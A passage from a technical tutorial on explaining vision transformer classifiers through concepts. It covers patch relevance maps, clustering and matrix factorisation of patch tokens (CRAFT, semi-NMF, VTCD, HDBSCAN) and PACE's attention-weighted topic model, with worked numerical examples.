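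| Method | Peak of the map inside the object's box | Change in the map after slight noise (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% | 1.94 |
| AttnLRP | 83% | 0.93 |
| RISE | 73% | 0.19 |
| Plain gradient | 65% | 2.69 |
| Attention rollout | 64% | 0.09 |

Grad-CAM averages the class gradient over all patches to get one weight per token dimension, then uses those weights to score each token. RISE covers random parts of the image in many runs and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the class score from its run.

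Rollout barely beat chance, since a random point would fall inside the box 61% of the time. Its stability is no advantage, because its maps were nearly flat and a blank map would be perfectly stable. Grad-CAM's 93% overstates how precisely its maps locate the object, because only 56% of their total intensity lay within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map.

A map that covers the object may still be wrong about what the classifier uses, since the classifier could be relying on the background. The benchmark tested for this by correlating the map with changes in the output when parts of the image change. Every method scored close to zero on every network, between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each change affected only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, which was probably too little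 to move the output measurably. The benchmark is good evidence that rollout is poor at locating objects, but it doesn't establish which method best reflects what the classifier uses.

Method rankings also varied a lot between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35, so a method that does well on one classifier may do badly on another. Computing time matters less, though sliding a grey square across the image took 11 seconds per image, compared with 41 milliseconds for rollout and 57 for AttnLRP.

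### Similarity to the class token

Another cheap signal is how similar each patch token is to the class token in the last layer. Shi and colleagues measure this by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity_j = (z_j · z_class) / (‖z_j‖ ‖z_class‖)

The similarity between a patch embedding and the class token measures how alike the two vectors are, while an attention weight determines how much of the patch's value enters the class token. Two tokens can be similar without exchanging any information if both received the same information from a third.

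Shi and colleagues masked image patches according to their similarity to the class token, then reran a ViT-B/16 trained on labels. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it by up to 1.2 points. Starting with the least similar patches instead cut accuracy by up to 60 points when 70% of the patches were masked. Keeping only the most similar patches would therefore discard most of the evidence the classifier needs.

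This fits their finding that the most similar patch lay inside the object's box in only 42.7% of images. If the boxes were about as large as those in Nishankar and colleagues' images, where a random point fell inside the box 61% of the time, the vision transformer did worse than chance.

Two training experiments support the explanation that training with one label per image lets information about the object spread into the background patches. Limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the share of images whose most similar patch was on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%. Using larger patches, which leave fewer background tokens, raised this share from 44% to 52% in a ViT-Base. Classification accuracy fell by about 8 points with the first change and about 7 with the second.

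The masking experiment by Shi and colleagues shows only that the classifier doesn't need the background's own content. They masked pixels, and a masked patch still has a token that can collect information from the object and pass it on, so background tokens may still be useful to the classifier.

### Applying the classifier's head to one patch

We can also score each patch for a given class by passing its token through the final normalisation and the prediction head, as if it were the class token. This needs no gradient and gives a separate map for every class. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested whether such maps can be trusted by comparing the average score of the patches on the object with that of the background patches in each image. For most models, they used tokens from the second-to-last layer.

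With ViT-B/16, the object scored higher than the background in 98.4% of images. With DeiT-S/16, another classifier trained on labels, it did so in only 1.4%, so the map was almost always inverted. CLIP-B/16 has no class head, so each patch was compared with the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the object scored higher in 2.0% of images. Every tested model that had learned from images and captions gave mostly inverted maps.

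A model can classify images accurately even when the background scores higher than the object. ViT-B/16 classified 91.2% of the images correctly and DeiT-S/16 90.6%. A version of ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the error, reached 92.4%, but the object outscored the background in only 6.4% of images. Differences in token length don't explain this pattern, because it remained when the researchers used cosines instead of raw scores.

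They also proved that equally accurate weights can produce opposite maps. Their toy image is a row of numbers, one from an object and the rest from random background. For each class, patch j's token holds a positive number e_j, which is larger the better the patch fits an object of that class. The best possible classifier adds these numbers over all patches, v = Σ_j e_j, and uses log v plus a constant as the class score. A one-layer transformer can compute this as follows:

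1. Attention gives every token equal weight and adds αv to each, where α is a scale factor in the value matrix.
2. The class token started at zero, so it now holds αv. Patch j has kept its own number and holds e_j + αv.
3. The head divides by α, takes the logarithm and adds the constant. Leaving out the constant, the class token scores log v and patch j scores log(v + e_j/α).

Changing α changes the patches' scores but not the class token's. Suppose the object's patch has e = 8 and two background patches have e = 1 each, so v = 10. With α = 1, the object scores log 18 and the background patches log 11. With α = −1, the object scores log 2 and the background patches log 9. The prediction uses log 10 in both cases. With a very large α, all patches score close to log 10, so the map is blank.

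All of these solutions have the same error, so the error alone can't make training favour one of them. Real prediction heads don't take a logarithm, but Schaffer and colleagues show that removing it changes neither the predicted class nor the direction of the map. The proof doesn't establish which solution a real model will reach. When Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images, some runs with identical data and settings gave opposite maps only because they started from different random weights.

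It's therefore worth checking the direction on a few hundred images with outlined objects before using this signal. A consistently inverted map could still be useful once flipped, but the inversion may not be consistent. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L, the maps were inverted for animals and showed no clear direction for other classes.

### Why the results for ViT-B/16 differ

Schaffer and colleagues and Shi and colleagues measured different things, so the 98.4% from the first study need not contradict the 42.7% from the second. The head's score depends on a token's position along the direction for the correct class. The cosine depends on all 768 dimensions, so a background token can be similar to the class token overall and still score low for the class. Schaffer and colleagues also compared averages, whereas Shi and colleagues looked only at the most similar patch, which one unusual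 background token can determine.

The choice of layer probably matters less, since Schaffer and colleagues still got 93.8% when they repeated their test on the last layer of ViT-B/16. The training data alone doesn't explain the gap, because a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes, like Shi and colleagues' model, scored 98.7%. Other details of training could still contribute, given how much sharpness-aware minimisation changed the result. Computing both scores on the same trained model would show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

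### When patch scores add up exactly

These uncertainties shrink when a linear head is applied to the average of the patch tokens, because the class score then splits exactly into one contribution per patch. If four patches score 9, 3, −2 and −2 for "ambulance", leaving out the head's constant, they contribute a quarter of those scores: 2.25, 0.75, −0.5 and −0.5. The image's score is their sum, 2. Since a patch's contribution is always proportional to its own score, the map can't be inverted as it can with a class token.

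Some models normalise the average instead of the individual tokens. This divides by a number that depends on the whole image but is the same for every patch, so we can hold it fixed and split the score as before.

The split gives each token's exact contribution to the score, but that contribution can depend on pixels outside the token's patch. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* tested Swin and MaxViT, two transformers that average their final tokens. At least one background position predicted the correct class in 89.2% of images for Swin and 90.3% for MaxViT. When the object was hidden, these figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%. Most of the class evidence in the background had therefore come from the object, which supports Shi and colleagues' explanation with a different test. Even when a background token contributes to the score, a concept found in it may describe the object.

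A class-token model has no such exact split. CDAM is a reasonable first choice for these models, since it accounts for the class and the token's content, and its scores did best when compared with the effects of actually removing patches. To check it on a new classifier, we can mask the lower-scoring half of the patches in a few hundred images, then mask the higher-scoring half instead, using the same fill both times. If the scores are good, masking the lower-scoring half should change the predictions much less.

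## Grouping patches by clustering and matrix factorisation

Once we have chosen a layer and a set of relevant patches, we have a table of numbers with one row per patch token. Two standard statistical methods can find concepts in this table. K-means clustering assigns each token to exactly one concept, while matrix factorisation describes each token as a mixture of concepts.

### K-means on four patches

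K-means looks for a chosen number of centres and assigns every token to one of them. If z_i is token i and μ_k(i) is the centre of its group, the aim is to minimise the total squared distance

E = Σ_i ‖z_i − μ_k(i)‖²

The algorithm starts from initial centres, often tokens picked at random, and repeats two steps until no token changes group:

1. Assign each token to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the average of its tokens.

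Suppose four patches have the tokens (2, 0, 2), (1, 0, 1), (0, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 2), and we want two groups. We start with patches 1 and 3 as the centres. Patch 2 has a squared distance of 2 from patch 1 and 14 from patch 3. For patch 4, the squared distances are 2 and 6. Patches 2 and 4 join patch 1's group, whose centre moves to (1.33, 0.33, 1.67). No patch changes group after that, and the total error is 2.

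Patch 4 is the sum of (1, 0, 1), the pattern in patches 1 and 2, and (0, 1, 1), the pattern in patch 3. K-means has to put it in one group, and which group depends on small choices. For example, if we first divide every token by its length, the best solution puts patch 4 with patch 3 instead. Either way, the concept map shows patch 4 as belonging entirely to one concept.

### Factorising the same patches

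Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows mixtures. Let Z be the table of tokens, C a table of coefficients with one row per patch, and D a dictionary with one row per concept. NMF solves

minimise ‖Z − CD‖², with no negative numbers in C or D

This is the factorisation that ICE uses, written with one row of coefficients per patch. The classic algorithm starts from positive numbers and alternates two updates, in which ∘ and the fraction bar work entry by entry:

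C ← C ∘ (ZDᵀ) / (CDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (CᵀZ) / (CᵀCD)

Each update multiplies the old entries by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. For patch 4, with the two parts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) held fixed, coefficients of (2, 1) become (1.2, 0.75) after one update and (1.14, 0.83) after two, and they approach (1, 1). The result for all four patches is exact:

| Patch | K-means group | Amount of (1, 0, 1) | Amount of (0, 1, 1) |
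|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | A | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | A | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 3) | B | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 2) | A | 1 | 1 |

Patch 4 is now half one concept and half the other, and it appears in both concept maps. Patches 1 and 2 contain the same concept at different strengths.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both methods minimise the same error under different constraints. K-means allows one non-zero coefficient per row, equal to 1. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows any coefficients but requires the concepts to be at right angles to each other. They compared the three methods on convolutional networks, with these results for ResNet-50:

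| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

NMF was nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable. Its concepts also tend to be easier to interpret because they can only add to each other, whereas in PCA a concept can be present in a negative amount and cancel part of another.

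### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, built a complete explanation method around NMF. It was an important step for convolutional networks, and later methods for transformers borrow from it. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including the ones it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the network and not the labels.
2. Cut random crops from these images, enlarge each crop to the full input size and run it through the network.
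3. Average a late layer's activations over all positions, which gives one vector per crop.
4. Factorise these vectors. The crops with the largest coefficients for a concept serve as its illustrations.
5. For a new image, solve only for the coefficients, as in ICE.

For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

ACE fills the area around each segment with a constant colour, which the network may react to. Crops avoid this problem and are a more natural input, because many networks were trained with crops. But averaging over positions discards the location of each concept. CRAFT recovers it by calculating how each coefficient responds to changes in the pixels. This step is unnecessary with patch tokens, because the coefficients already form a map.

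**Recursion.** Late layers tend to merge everything in a class, so a late concept can blend several different things. CRAFT can split such a concept by taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. Fel, Picard and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick the odd one out of five crops. Non-experts were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for the sub-concepts. Machine learning experts were right 70% and 75% of the time, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.18). The benefit was clearer when people saw a single crop and chose whether it fitted better with the crops for the concept or those for the sub-concept. They chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time.

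**Importance.** CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficients by a random number M_i between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and passes them through the rest of the network to get a class score Y. It repeats this with many random draws. The total Sobol index of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If Y = M₁M₂, each has an index of 4/7. These add up to more than one because neither concept has any effect without the other, and both indices include this interaction. TCAV's gradients only measure the effect of a tiny change, so they can miss such interactions.

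CRAFT also sometimes helped people predict what a classifier would do. For a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, participants correctly predicted 91% to 97% of its answers on new images after studying CRAFT's explanations, compared with 69% to 73% after studying ACE's and 56% to 66% with no explanations. For a classifier that separated two species of fox, CRAFT didn't help.

A model can make different predictions from its original activations and an accurate reconstruction of them, so *FACE* (2025) adds a term to the NMF objective that penalises differences between the two predictions.

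### Why plain NMF fails on transformer tokens

CRAFT assumes that activations are never negative. This holds for many convolutional networks because their layers end in ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformer tokens have many negative entries, which CRAFT can't reproduce because it approximates each token by adding non-negative parts in non-negative amounts. The closest it can get to the token (1, −1) is (1, 0).

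The negative entries come partly from GELU, the function that most vision transformers use in place of ReLU, and partly from each layer then multiplying GELU's output by a matrix with both positive and negative weights. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to GELU, but GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, and the tokens would have negative entries even with ReLU because of the matrix.

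We could set the negative entries to zero, but this might remove half the information. We could instead add a constant to every entry, but then all tokens share a large common component, which the factorisation has to reproduce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that such preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations. We could also factorise the GELU outputs, where replacing the small negative values with zero does little harm. However, those outputs cover only what one layer adds to the token.

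The usual solution is to relax the constraints. Semi-NMF requires only the coefficients to be non-negative and allows dictionary entries of either sign. It alternates between solving for the dictionary by ordinary least squares and updating the coefficients. Each concept is still either absent or present in a positive amount, so the concept maps can be read as before. But two concepts can now cancel. For instance, the token (0, 1) is the sum of the dictionary entries (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so both concept maps are bright at that patch even though the entries' first numbers cancel to zero.

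Convex NMF requires every concept to be a weighted average of real tokens:

Z ≈ C(GZ), with no negative numbers in C or G, and each row of G adding up to one

Despite the name, Z can have negative entries. In the example with four patches, patches 2 and 3 could serve as the concepts, and patch 4 would be patch 2 plus a third of patch 3. The concepts stay close to vectors that the classifier produces, but the tighter constraint makes reconstruction worse.

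Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, fitted 2,000 concepts to DINOv2's tokens with each method. Semi-NMF explained 67% of the variance and convex NMF 55%, while the best sparse autoencoder reached 90%. In a second test, they made collages of four objects and checked whether any single concept indicated that a given object was present. For a standard vision transformer, accuracy was 84% with semi-NMF, 77% with k-means and 76% with convex NMF. These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because the sets contained only 9 to 20 objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The test also disadvantages k-means, which assigns each four-object collage to a single cluster.

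The relaxed methods also work with CRAFT's crops. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) cuts each image into 16 squares, enlarges each one, and factorises the resulting class tokens with semi-NMF. This takes 16 runs of the classifier per image instead of one, but each vector can only contain information from its own square, whereas a patch token may contain information about an object elsewhere in the image.

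### VTCD, a design for video transformers

Kowal and colleagues developed VTCD to explain transformers that process video. Random crops are inefficient for video because there are so many possible regions in space and time. VTCD instead forms regions from the model's own vectors:

1. Run 30 videos through the model and store the keys from every attention head in every layer.
2. Divide each video into about 12 connected regions with SLIC, a version of k-means that also keeps each cluster compact in space and time.
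3. Average the keys in each region.
4. Group the regions from all videos with convex NMF, separately for each head.

The same procedure would work for images if the time dimension were dropped. Averaging over regions makes the concept maps less speckled but makes concepts spread across a scene, such as fog, hard to find.

Concepts found from regions formed this way matched objects much better than concepts found from random crops. In a model trained to track hidden objects, the best VTCD concept for the containers had an overlap of 73.8% with their true outlines, compared with 43.3% for the best concept from random crops. The model's own output, which it had learned from labelled examples, scored 78.2%. For the tracked object itself, the VTCD concept scored 19.2%, the random-crop concept 3.0% and the model's output 36.8%.

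Removing one concept at a time had little effect, because other attention heads often carry similar information. Kowal and colleagues therefore removed many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all layers, and repeated this 4,000 times for most models. A concept is important if performance tends to be low in the rounds where it is removed.

They used the same procedure to rank whole attention heads in VideoMAE, an action recognition model, for six classes in which something spills. Removing the least important third of the heads cut computation by 33% and raised accuracy on these classes from 37.1% to 41.4%. Removing half cut computation by 50% and gave 37.8% accuracy. The ranking therefore identified heads that these classes don't need. However, the gain is for six related classes in one model, and they don't compare it with removing the same number of heads at random. Pruning also produces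 a different classifier, so it is a use of the explanation rather than part of it.

### Density-based clusters for curved structures

K-means works best when clusters are round, and factorisation describes concepts as straight directions, but tokens may not follow either pattern. For example, as a dog turns its head from profile to front, the tokens for the head might trace an arc. A single k-means centre would be the average of these tokens, which lies off the arc and matches no real token. Several centres would split the arc into arbitrary pieces.

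Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, define a concept as a region of any shape in which tokens are densely packed. They analysed four vision transformers with 12 layers each, using about 316,000 vectors per layer. Each vector was the average of a block of 4 by 4 patch tokens. Their method has three steps:

1. Reduce each vector from 768 numbers to 50 with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together.
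2. Measure the distance between points a and b as the largest of three numbers: the ordinary distance between them, the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the same distance for b. This pushes isolated points away from everything else.
3. Join points into groups, nearest first, and keep the groups of at least 50 points that hold together over a wide range of distances. Mark the remaining points as noise.

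The last two steps are the HDBSCAN algorithm. It can group all the points along an arc into one cluster, and it determines the number of clusters itself.

Two runs with different random starts agreed with a score of about 0.84 in the late layers, where 1 means identical clusters. The score measures how closely the runs agree on which pairs of points belong together, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance. With hard clusters, two random assignments to 100 equal groups would agree on 98% of pairs. The methods also classified many points as noise, particularly in the early layers. Vielhaben and colleagues suspect that they had too few samples in those regions, and both algorithms are too slow to use many more.

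Density-based clustering had a small advantage over k-means for patch tokens. Vielhaben and colleagues reasoned that the clusters in one layer should resemble those in a neighbouring layer more than those in any other. Density-based clusters passed this test in 90% to 100% of layers, depending on the model, and k-means clusters in 81% to 100%. The two methods scored equally on two of the four models. The gap was wider for class tokens.

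Density-based clusters are also less useful for explaining predictions. K-means and factorisation can both rebuild a token from its concepts, and we can pass the rebuilt token through the classifier. HDBSCAN gives each token a degree of membership in each cluster but no way to rebuild the token, so it is better suited to surveying what a layer contains than to testing what the classifier uses.

### How many concepts

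Adding concepts nearly always reduces the reconstruction error, so we can't choose the number of concepts by minimising the error alone. With four concepts for four patches, the error is zero but we have learned nothing. A common rule is to plot the error against the number of concepts and choose the "elbow", the point after which the error falls only slowly.

The silhouette score measures how well each token fits its group. If a is a token's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

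s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

In the k-means example, patches 1 and 2 have scores of 0.62, and patch 4, the mixture, has 0.42. VTCD chooses the number of concepts with an elbow rule based on this score, as did the earlier work on clustering DINO's keys. HDBSCAN requires a minimum cluster size instead of the number of concepts, which has the same trade-off. If the minimum is too small, noise can form clusters, and if it is too large, separate clusters merge.

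With too few concepts, a single map highlights unrelated things, such as a dog's ear and the cushion beside it. With too many, several maps divide one object, and the boundaries shift from image to image. Fitting two dictionaries, one with twice as many concepts as the other, helps to tell these cases apart. If the larger dictionary splits a concept into recognisable parts, the smaller one had too few concepts.

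### One class or all classes

A dictionary for one class can be small, and its concepts are often specific, but it can only describe an image in terms of that class. Fel, Picard and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 that classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT attributed the mistake to two concepts from the shovel dictionary, "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in photographs of people clearing snow. This explanation is plausible, but the dictionary came from images the network had classified as shovels, so it probably had no entry for a space suit.

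This failure shows up as a concept map that is bright on something unlike the concept's example crops. We can check for it by also mapping the reconstruction error at each patch. A large error on the suit would mean that the dictionary doesn't represent it well.

A dictionary for all classes can include both kinds of trousers, but it needs many more concepts. If it is too small, common patterns such as grass and sky take up most of the entries, and one map may cover both a bird's beak and the spout of a teapot. Rare classes are represented worst because they contribute little to the total error.

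### Random starts

K-means can stop at a poor solution. If we start the four-patch example from patches 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, patches 1 and 2 form one group and patches 3 and 4 the other. Patch 4 is now equally far from both centres, so it stays in its group. The error is 4, twice that of the best solution.

Factorisation has the same problem. Finding the best NMF solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Solutions are also often not unique (*A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF*, 2025). In the four-patch example, the parts are unique up to scale because each one occurs alone in some patch. If the only patches were (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3), the parts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) would rebuild them exactly, but so would the two patches themselves. Different runs can therefore find different concepts for two things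 that always appear together, such as a wheel and its tyre.

We can easily see the failure by refitting the dictionary from a new random start and comparing the maps for the same images. An "ear" concept from the first run may be missing from the second, or split in two. Running the algorithm several times and keeping the solution with the lowest error helps avoid poor solutions, but it gives us no basis for choosing between two that fit equally well.

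Agreement between runs is only informative if the runs start from different points. FACE calculates a fixed starting point from the data, which makes its results repeatable but doesn't show that they are right. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that some reported agreement between sparse autoencoders came from giving every run the same initial dictionary.

They also found that cosine similarity can overstate agreement, because tokens share a common offset from zero that makes even unrelated concepts look similar. The average cosine between pairs of DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.298, and it fell to about zero after they subtracted the mean token. The offset may have inflated the scores that Fel, Lubana and colleagues reported for semi-NMF (0.925) and convex NMF (0.933), particularly since both dictionaries contained near-duplicate concepts. Subtracting the mean before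 comparing dictionaries avoids the problem.

### Clusters that follow position or background

In early layers, patches often cluster by location. In three of the four models that Vielhaben and colleagues studied, the link between clusters and location weakened most between layers 6 and 7. In the fourth, which was trained with labels, the clusters changed most between layers 9 and 10, where they suddenly began to match the classes.

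A positional concept's map is bright in the same part of every image, whatever that part shows. We can find these concepts by averaging each concept's map over a few hundred varied images. The average should be fairly even for a concept that can appear anywhere, while a positional concept leaves a distinct bright area in one corner or along one edge. A mild pattern in the average is normal, because photographs usually have the subject in the middle and the sky at the top.

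Positional concepts aren't always errors. In both video models that Kowal and colleagues examined most closely, the third most important concept marked a fixed region of the frame. The models seem to use such regions as a spatial reference. Concepts from a later layer would be more recognisable, but they would hide this part of how the model works.

If a background concept's map shows scattered single patches of sky or wall, this suggests that the fit included high-norm tokens. If the map covers a whole area of grass or water, the concept is real but may be irrelevant to the prediction. Keeping only the patches with high relevance scores removes many background concepts, but it also removes useful concepts if the scores are wrong. A classifier could well rely on background such as the vegetation and tree trunks in CRAFT's "chain saw" dictionary.

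## Grouping patches with attention as a weight

K-means and factorisation give every token in the table the same weight. To focus them on the patches that matter, we have to remove the others first, and any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. PACE (Wang et al., 2024) keeps all the patches and weights them by the class token's attention. In an image with 197 tokens, a patch that receives 20% of the attention counts as about 39 patches.

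The design comes from topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of topics and each word as an example of one topic. In PACE, the documents are images, the words are patch tokens and the topics are concepts. *Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents VALC, a related method for text with almost the same structure. VALC differs from PACE in two places where PACE has problems.

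### Five criteria for an explanation

PACE starts from five properties that a good explanation should have:

- Faithfulness: the concepts in an image should be enough to recover the classifier's prediction. The test fits a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, from each image's concept shares to the predicted class and measures its accuracy on new images.
- Stability: the shares should barely change when the image changes slightly. If θ is the list of shares for an image and θ′ the list for an altered copy, the score is ‖θ − θ′‖ / ‖θ‖, and lower is better.
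- Sparsity: each image should involve few concepts. With K concepts in total, the score is the fraction of them with a share below 0.1/K.
- Multi-level structure: the method should describe the whole dataset, each image and each patch.
- Parsimony: K should be small.

A dictionary can give sparse explanations without being parsimonious. If three images each contain a single, different concept, their explanations are sparse. But if the dictionary also has a fourth concept that is the average of the other three, it is larger than it needs to be.

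A method that gave every image the same shares would get a perfect stability score of 0, so stability is only informative alongside faithfulness. The last two criteria describe a method's design more than its performance, because K is a setting and a method either outputs all three levels or doesn't.

### How PACE models an image

Each concept k is a Gaussian distribution over tokens, with mean μ_k and covariance matrix S_k. PACE assumes that the tokens of an image arose in the following way:

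1. Draw the image's concept shares θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to one. It has one parameter α_k per concept, and small values favour images with few concepts.
2. For each patch j, draw one concept, using the shares as probabilities.
3. Draw the patch's token from that concept's Gaussian J × a_j times, where J is the number of tokens and a_j is the patch's class-token attention in the last layer, averaged over the heads.
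4. Average the patches' concepts and draw the classifier's predicted label from a softmax regression on this average.
5. Take a second image and draw a yes-or-no answer to whether it is an altered copy of the first, based on how similar their concepts are.

The model is useful because it lets us work backwards from the tokens, the attention and the predicted label to the concepts that probably produced them, even though no image actually arises this way.

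J × a_j is the patch's virtual count. It is rarely a whole number, but the formulas also work for fractions. Because the attention weights add up to one, the average virtual count is 1.

An ordinary mixture of Gaussians would include only the tokens. Steps 4 and 5 are meant to make the concepts faithful and stable. Step 4 weights all patches equally in its average, a patch of sky as much as a patch of the bird, so attention has no direct effect on the link between the concepts and the label.

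### The objective

We can't compute the exact probabilities of all possible shares and assignments. PACE uses variational inference, which replaces them with a simpler approximation and adjusts it to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the data. The approximation has two sets of numbers for each image. φ_jk is the probability that patch j belongs to concept k, and the γ_k are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the image's shares. The objective has three parts:

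L = L_e + L_f + L_s

The first part measures how well the concepts describe the tokens:

L_e = Σ_j Σ_k φ_jk a_j (−½ D_jk − ½ log|S_k|) + terms for the prior

D_jk = (z_j − μ_k)ᵀ S_k⁻¹ (z_j − μ_k)

D_jk is the squared distance from token z_j to the centre of concept k, measured in units of the concept's spread. The determinant |S_k| is larger for wider concepts, which have a lower density at their centre because they cover more space. The prior terms keep the shares close to the Dirichlet distribution and the assignments close to the shares.

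The second part is for faithfulness:

L_f = η_ŷ · φ̄ − log Σ_c exp(η_c · φ̄)

Here φ̄ is the average of φ over the image's patches, η_c is a learned list of K weights for class c, and ŷ is the class that the classifier predicted. L_f is the log probability that the softmax regression gives to that prediction.

The third part is for stability:

L_s = β · (φ̄ ∘ φ̄′) − log Σ_f exp(β · (φ̄ ∘ φ̄_f))

The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two lists, and β is another learned list of weights. φ̄′ belongs to the altered copy, and f runs over other images. L_s is high when an image's concepts resemble those of its altered copy more than those of other images.

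Wang and colleagues also prove that L can't exceed the sum of three mutual informations plus a constant. These measure how much knowing the concepts tells us about the tokens, the predicted label, and the concepts of the altered copy. They conclude that maximising L is equivalent to maximising this sum, but the proof only shows that L is a lower bound on it, up to the constant.

The bound is also nearly trivial for two of the three parts. L_f is the log of a probability, so it can't exceed zero, which is the lowest value mutual information can take. The inequality for L_f therefore holds even for useless concepts. Under the proof's assumptions, L_s can't exceed 1, so a constant of 1 is enough to make its inequality true as well. The experiments are better evidence for faithfulness and stability than the theorem is.

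### The update rules

Setting the derivatives of the objective to zero should give a formula for each unknown. The paper prints these four:

φ_jk ∝ |S_k|^(−1/2) exp[Ψ(γ_k) − Ψ(Σ_i γ_i) − ½ a_j D_jk + r_k / J]

γ_k = α_k + Σ_j φ_jk a_j

μ_k = Σ φ_jk a_j z_j / Σ φ_jk a_j

S_k = Σ φ_jk a_j (z_j − μ_k)(z_j − μ_k)ᵀ / Σ φ_jk a_j

The first two formulas apply to one image at a time, while the last two sum over all patches of all images. For each patch, we rescale the φ_jk to add up to one.

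Ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The difference Ψ(γ_k) − Ψ(Σ_i γ_i) is the expected value of log θ_k, so a concept that is already common in an image gets a head start at each of its patches. The number r_k combines the effects of L_f and L_s. Its label part is

η_ŷ,k − (the average of η_c,k over classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities)

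This is positive for concepts that count in favour of the predicted class. We get the image's shares θ_k by dividing each γ_k by the sum of all the γ_k.

### One update by hand

Suppose an image has four patches, and the current assignments put the first two in concept A and the last two in concept B:

| Token | Attention | Virtual count (J = 4) | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | A |
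| (2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | A |
| (4, 0) | 0.6 | 2.4 | B |
| (5, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |

The first coordinate of B's new mean is

(0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 5) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 3.4 / 0.8 = 4.25

Without attention, B's mean would be 4.5. B's variance along the first axis is 0.1875 instead of 0.25, so the concept moves towards the patch with the most attention and has less spread. A's mean is 1 either way, because its two patches have equal attention. Leaving out the prior α, B's share of the image is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 if all patches counted equally.

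Using virtual counts in place of the attention weights would give the same mean and variance, because the factor J cancels from the numerator and denominator.

In this example, all four tokens have a second coordinate of zero, so B's variance along that axis is zero and S_B has no inverse. The same can happen in 768 dimensions if a concept has fewer than 769 tokens. VALC avoids this by adding a prior distribution for the means and covariances. PACE's printed formulas have no such safeguard, so an implementation should at least add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix.

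### Fitting and inference

For the fitting stage, PACE needs the attention weights and predicted labels as well as the tokens, for both the training images and their altered copies. It then repeats two steps:

1. For every image, update φ and γ with the current concepts.
2. Update the means and covariances of all concepts from all images.

Gradient descent fits the weights η and β at the same time. Fitting took no more than a day on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

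In the inference stage, PACE alternates between updating φ and γ for the new image until they stop changing.

We can show the result at three levels by illustrating each concept with the training patches nearest to its mean, listing the concepts in an image by their shares, and drawing φ as a set of concept maps. On photographs of birds, the main concepts for the black-footed albatross appeared to be ocean background, brown feathers and long wings. For the crested auklet they were an orange beak, grey feathers, and rocks or moss. The researchers named the concepts by looking at the nearest patches. The ocean concept suggests that the classifier may use habitat, but its presence in the images doesn't establish that.

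In the concept maps, a φ of 0.5 for each of two concepts means that either could have produced the token, not that the patch contains half of each. Under this model, a patch that is both yellow and ridged still belongs to only one concept, whereas factorisation allows it to belong to more than one.

### Results on four datasets

Wang and colleagues tested PACE on ViT-Base with 100 concepts and four image datasets. Color is an artificial set of 2,000 images of coloured squares on black, with red and yellow in one class and green and blue in the other. Flower has 102 flower classes, Cars has 196 car models, and CUB has 200 bird species.

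They compared PACE with CRAFT, also with 100 concepts, and four attribution methods. SHAP and LIME estimate the importance of each input from the effect of changing the inputs, and saliency and AGI use gradients. These four methods produced 768 scores per image, one for each dimension of the model's vectors, which the researchers treated as if they were concepts. Higher scores are better for faithfulness and sparsity, and lower scores for stability:

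| Criterion and dataset | PACE | Saliency | AGI | SHAP | LIME | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Color | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
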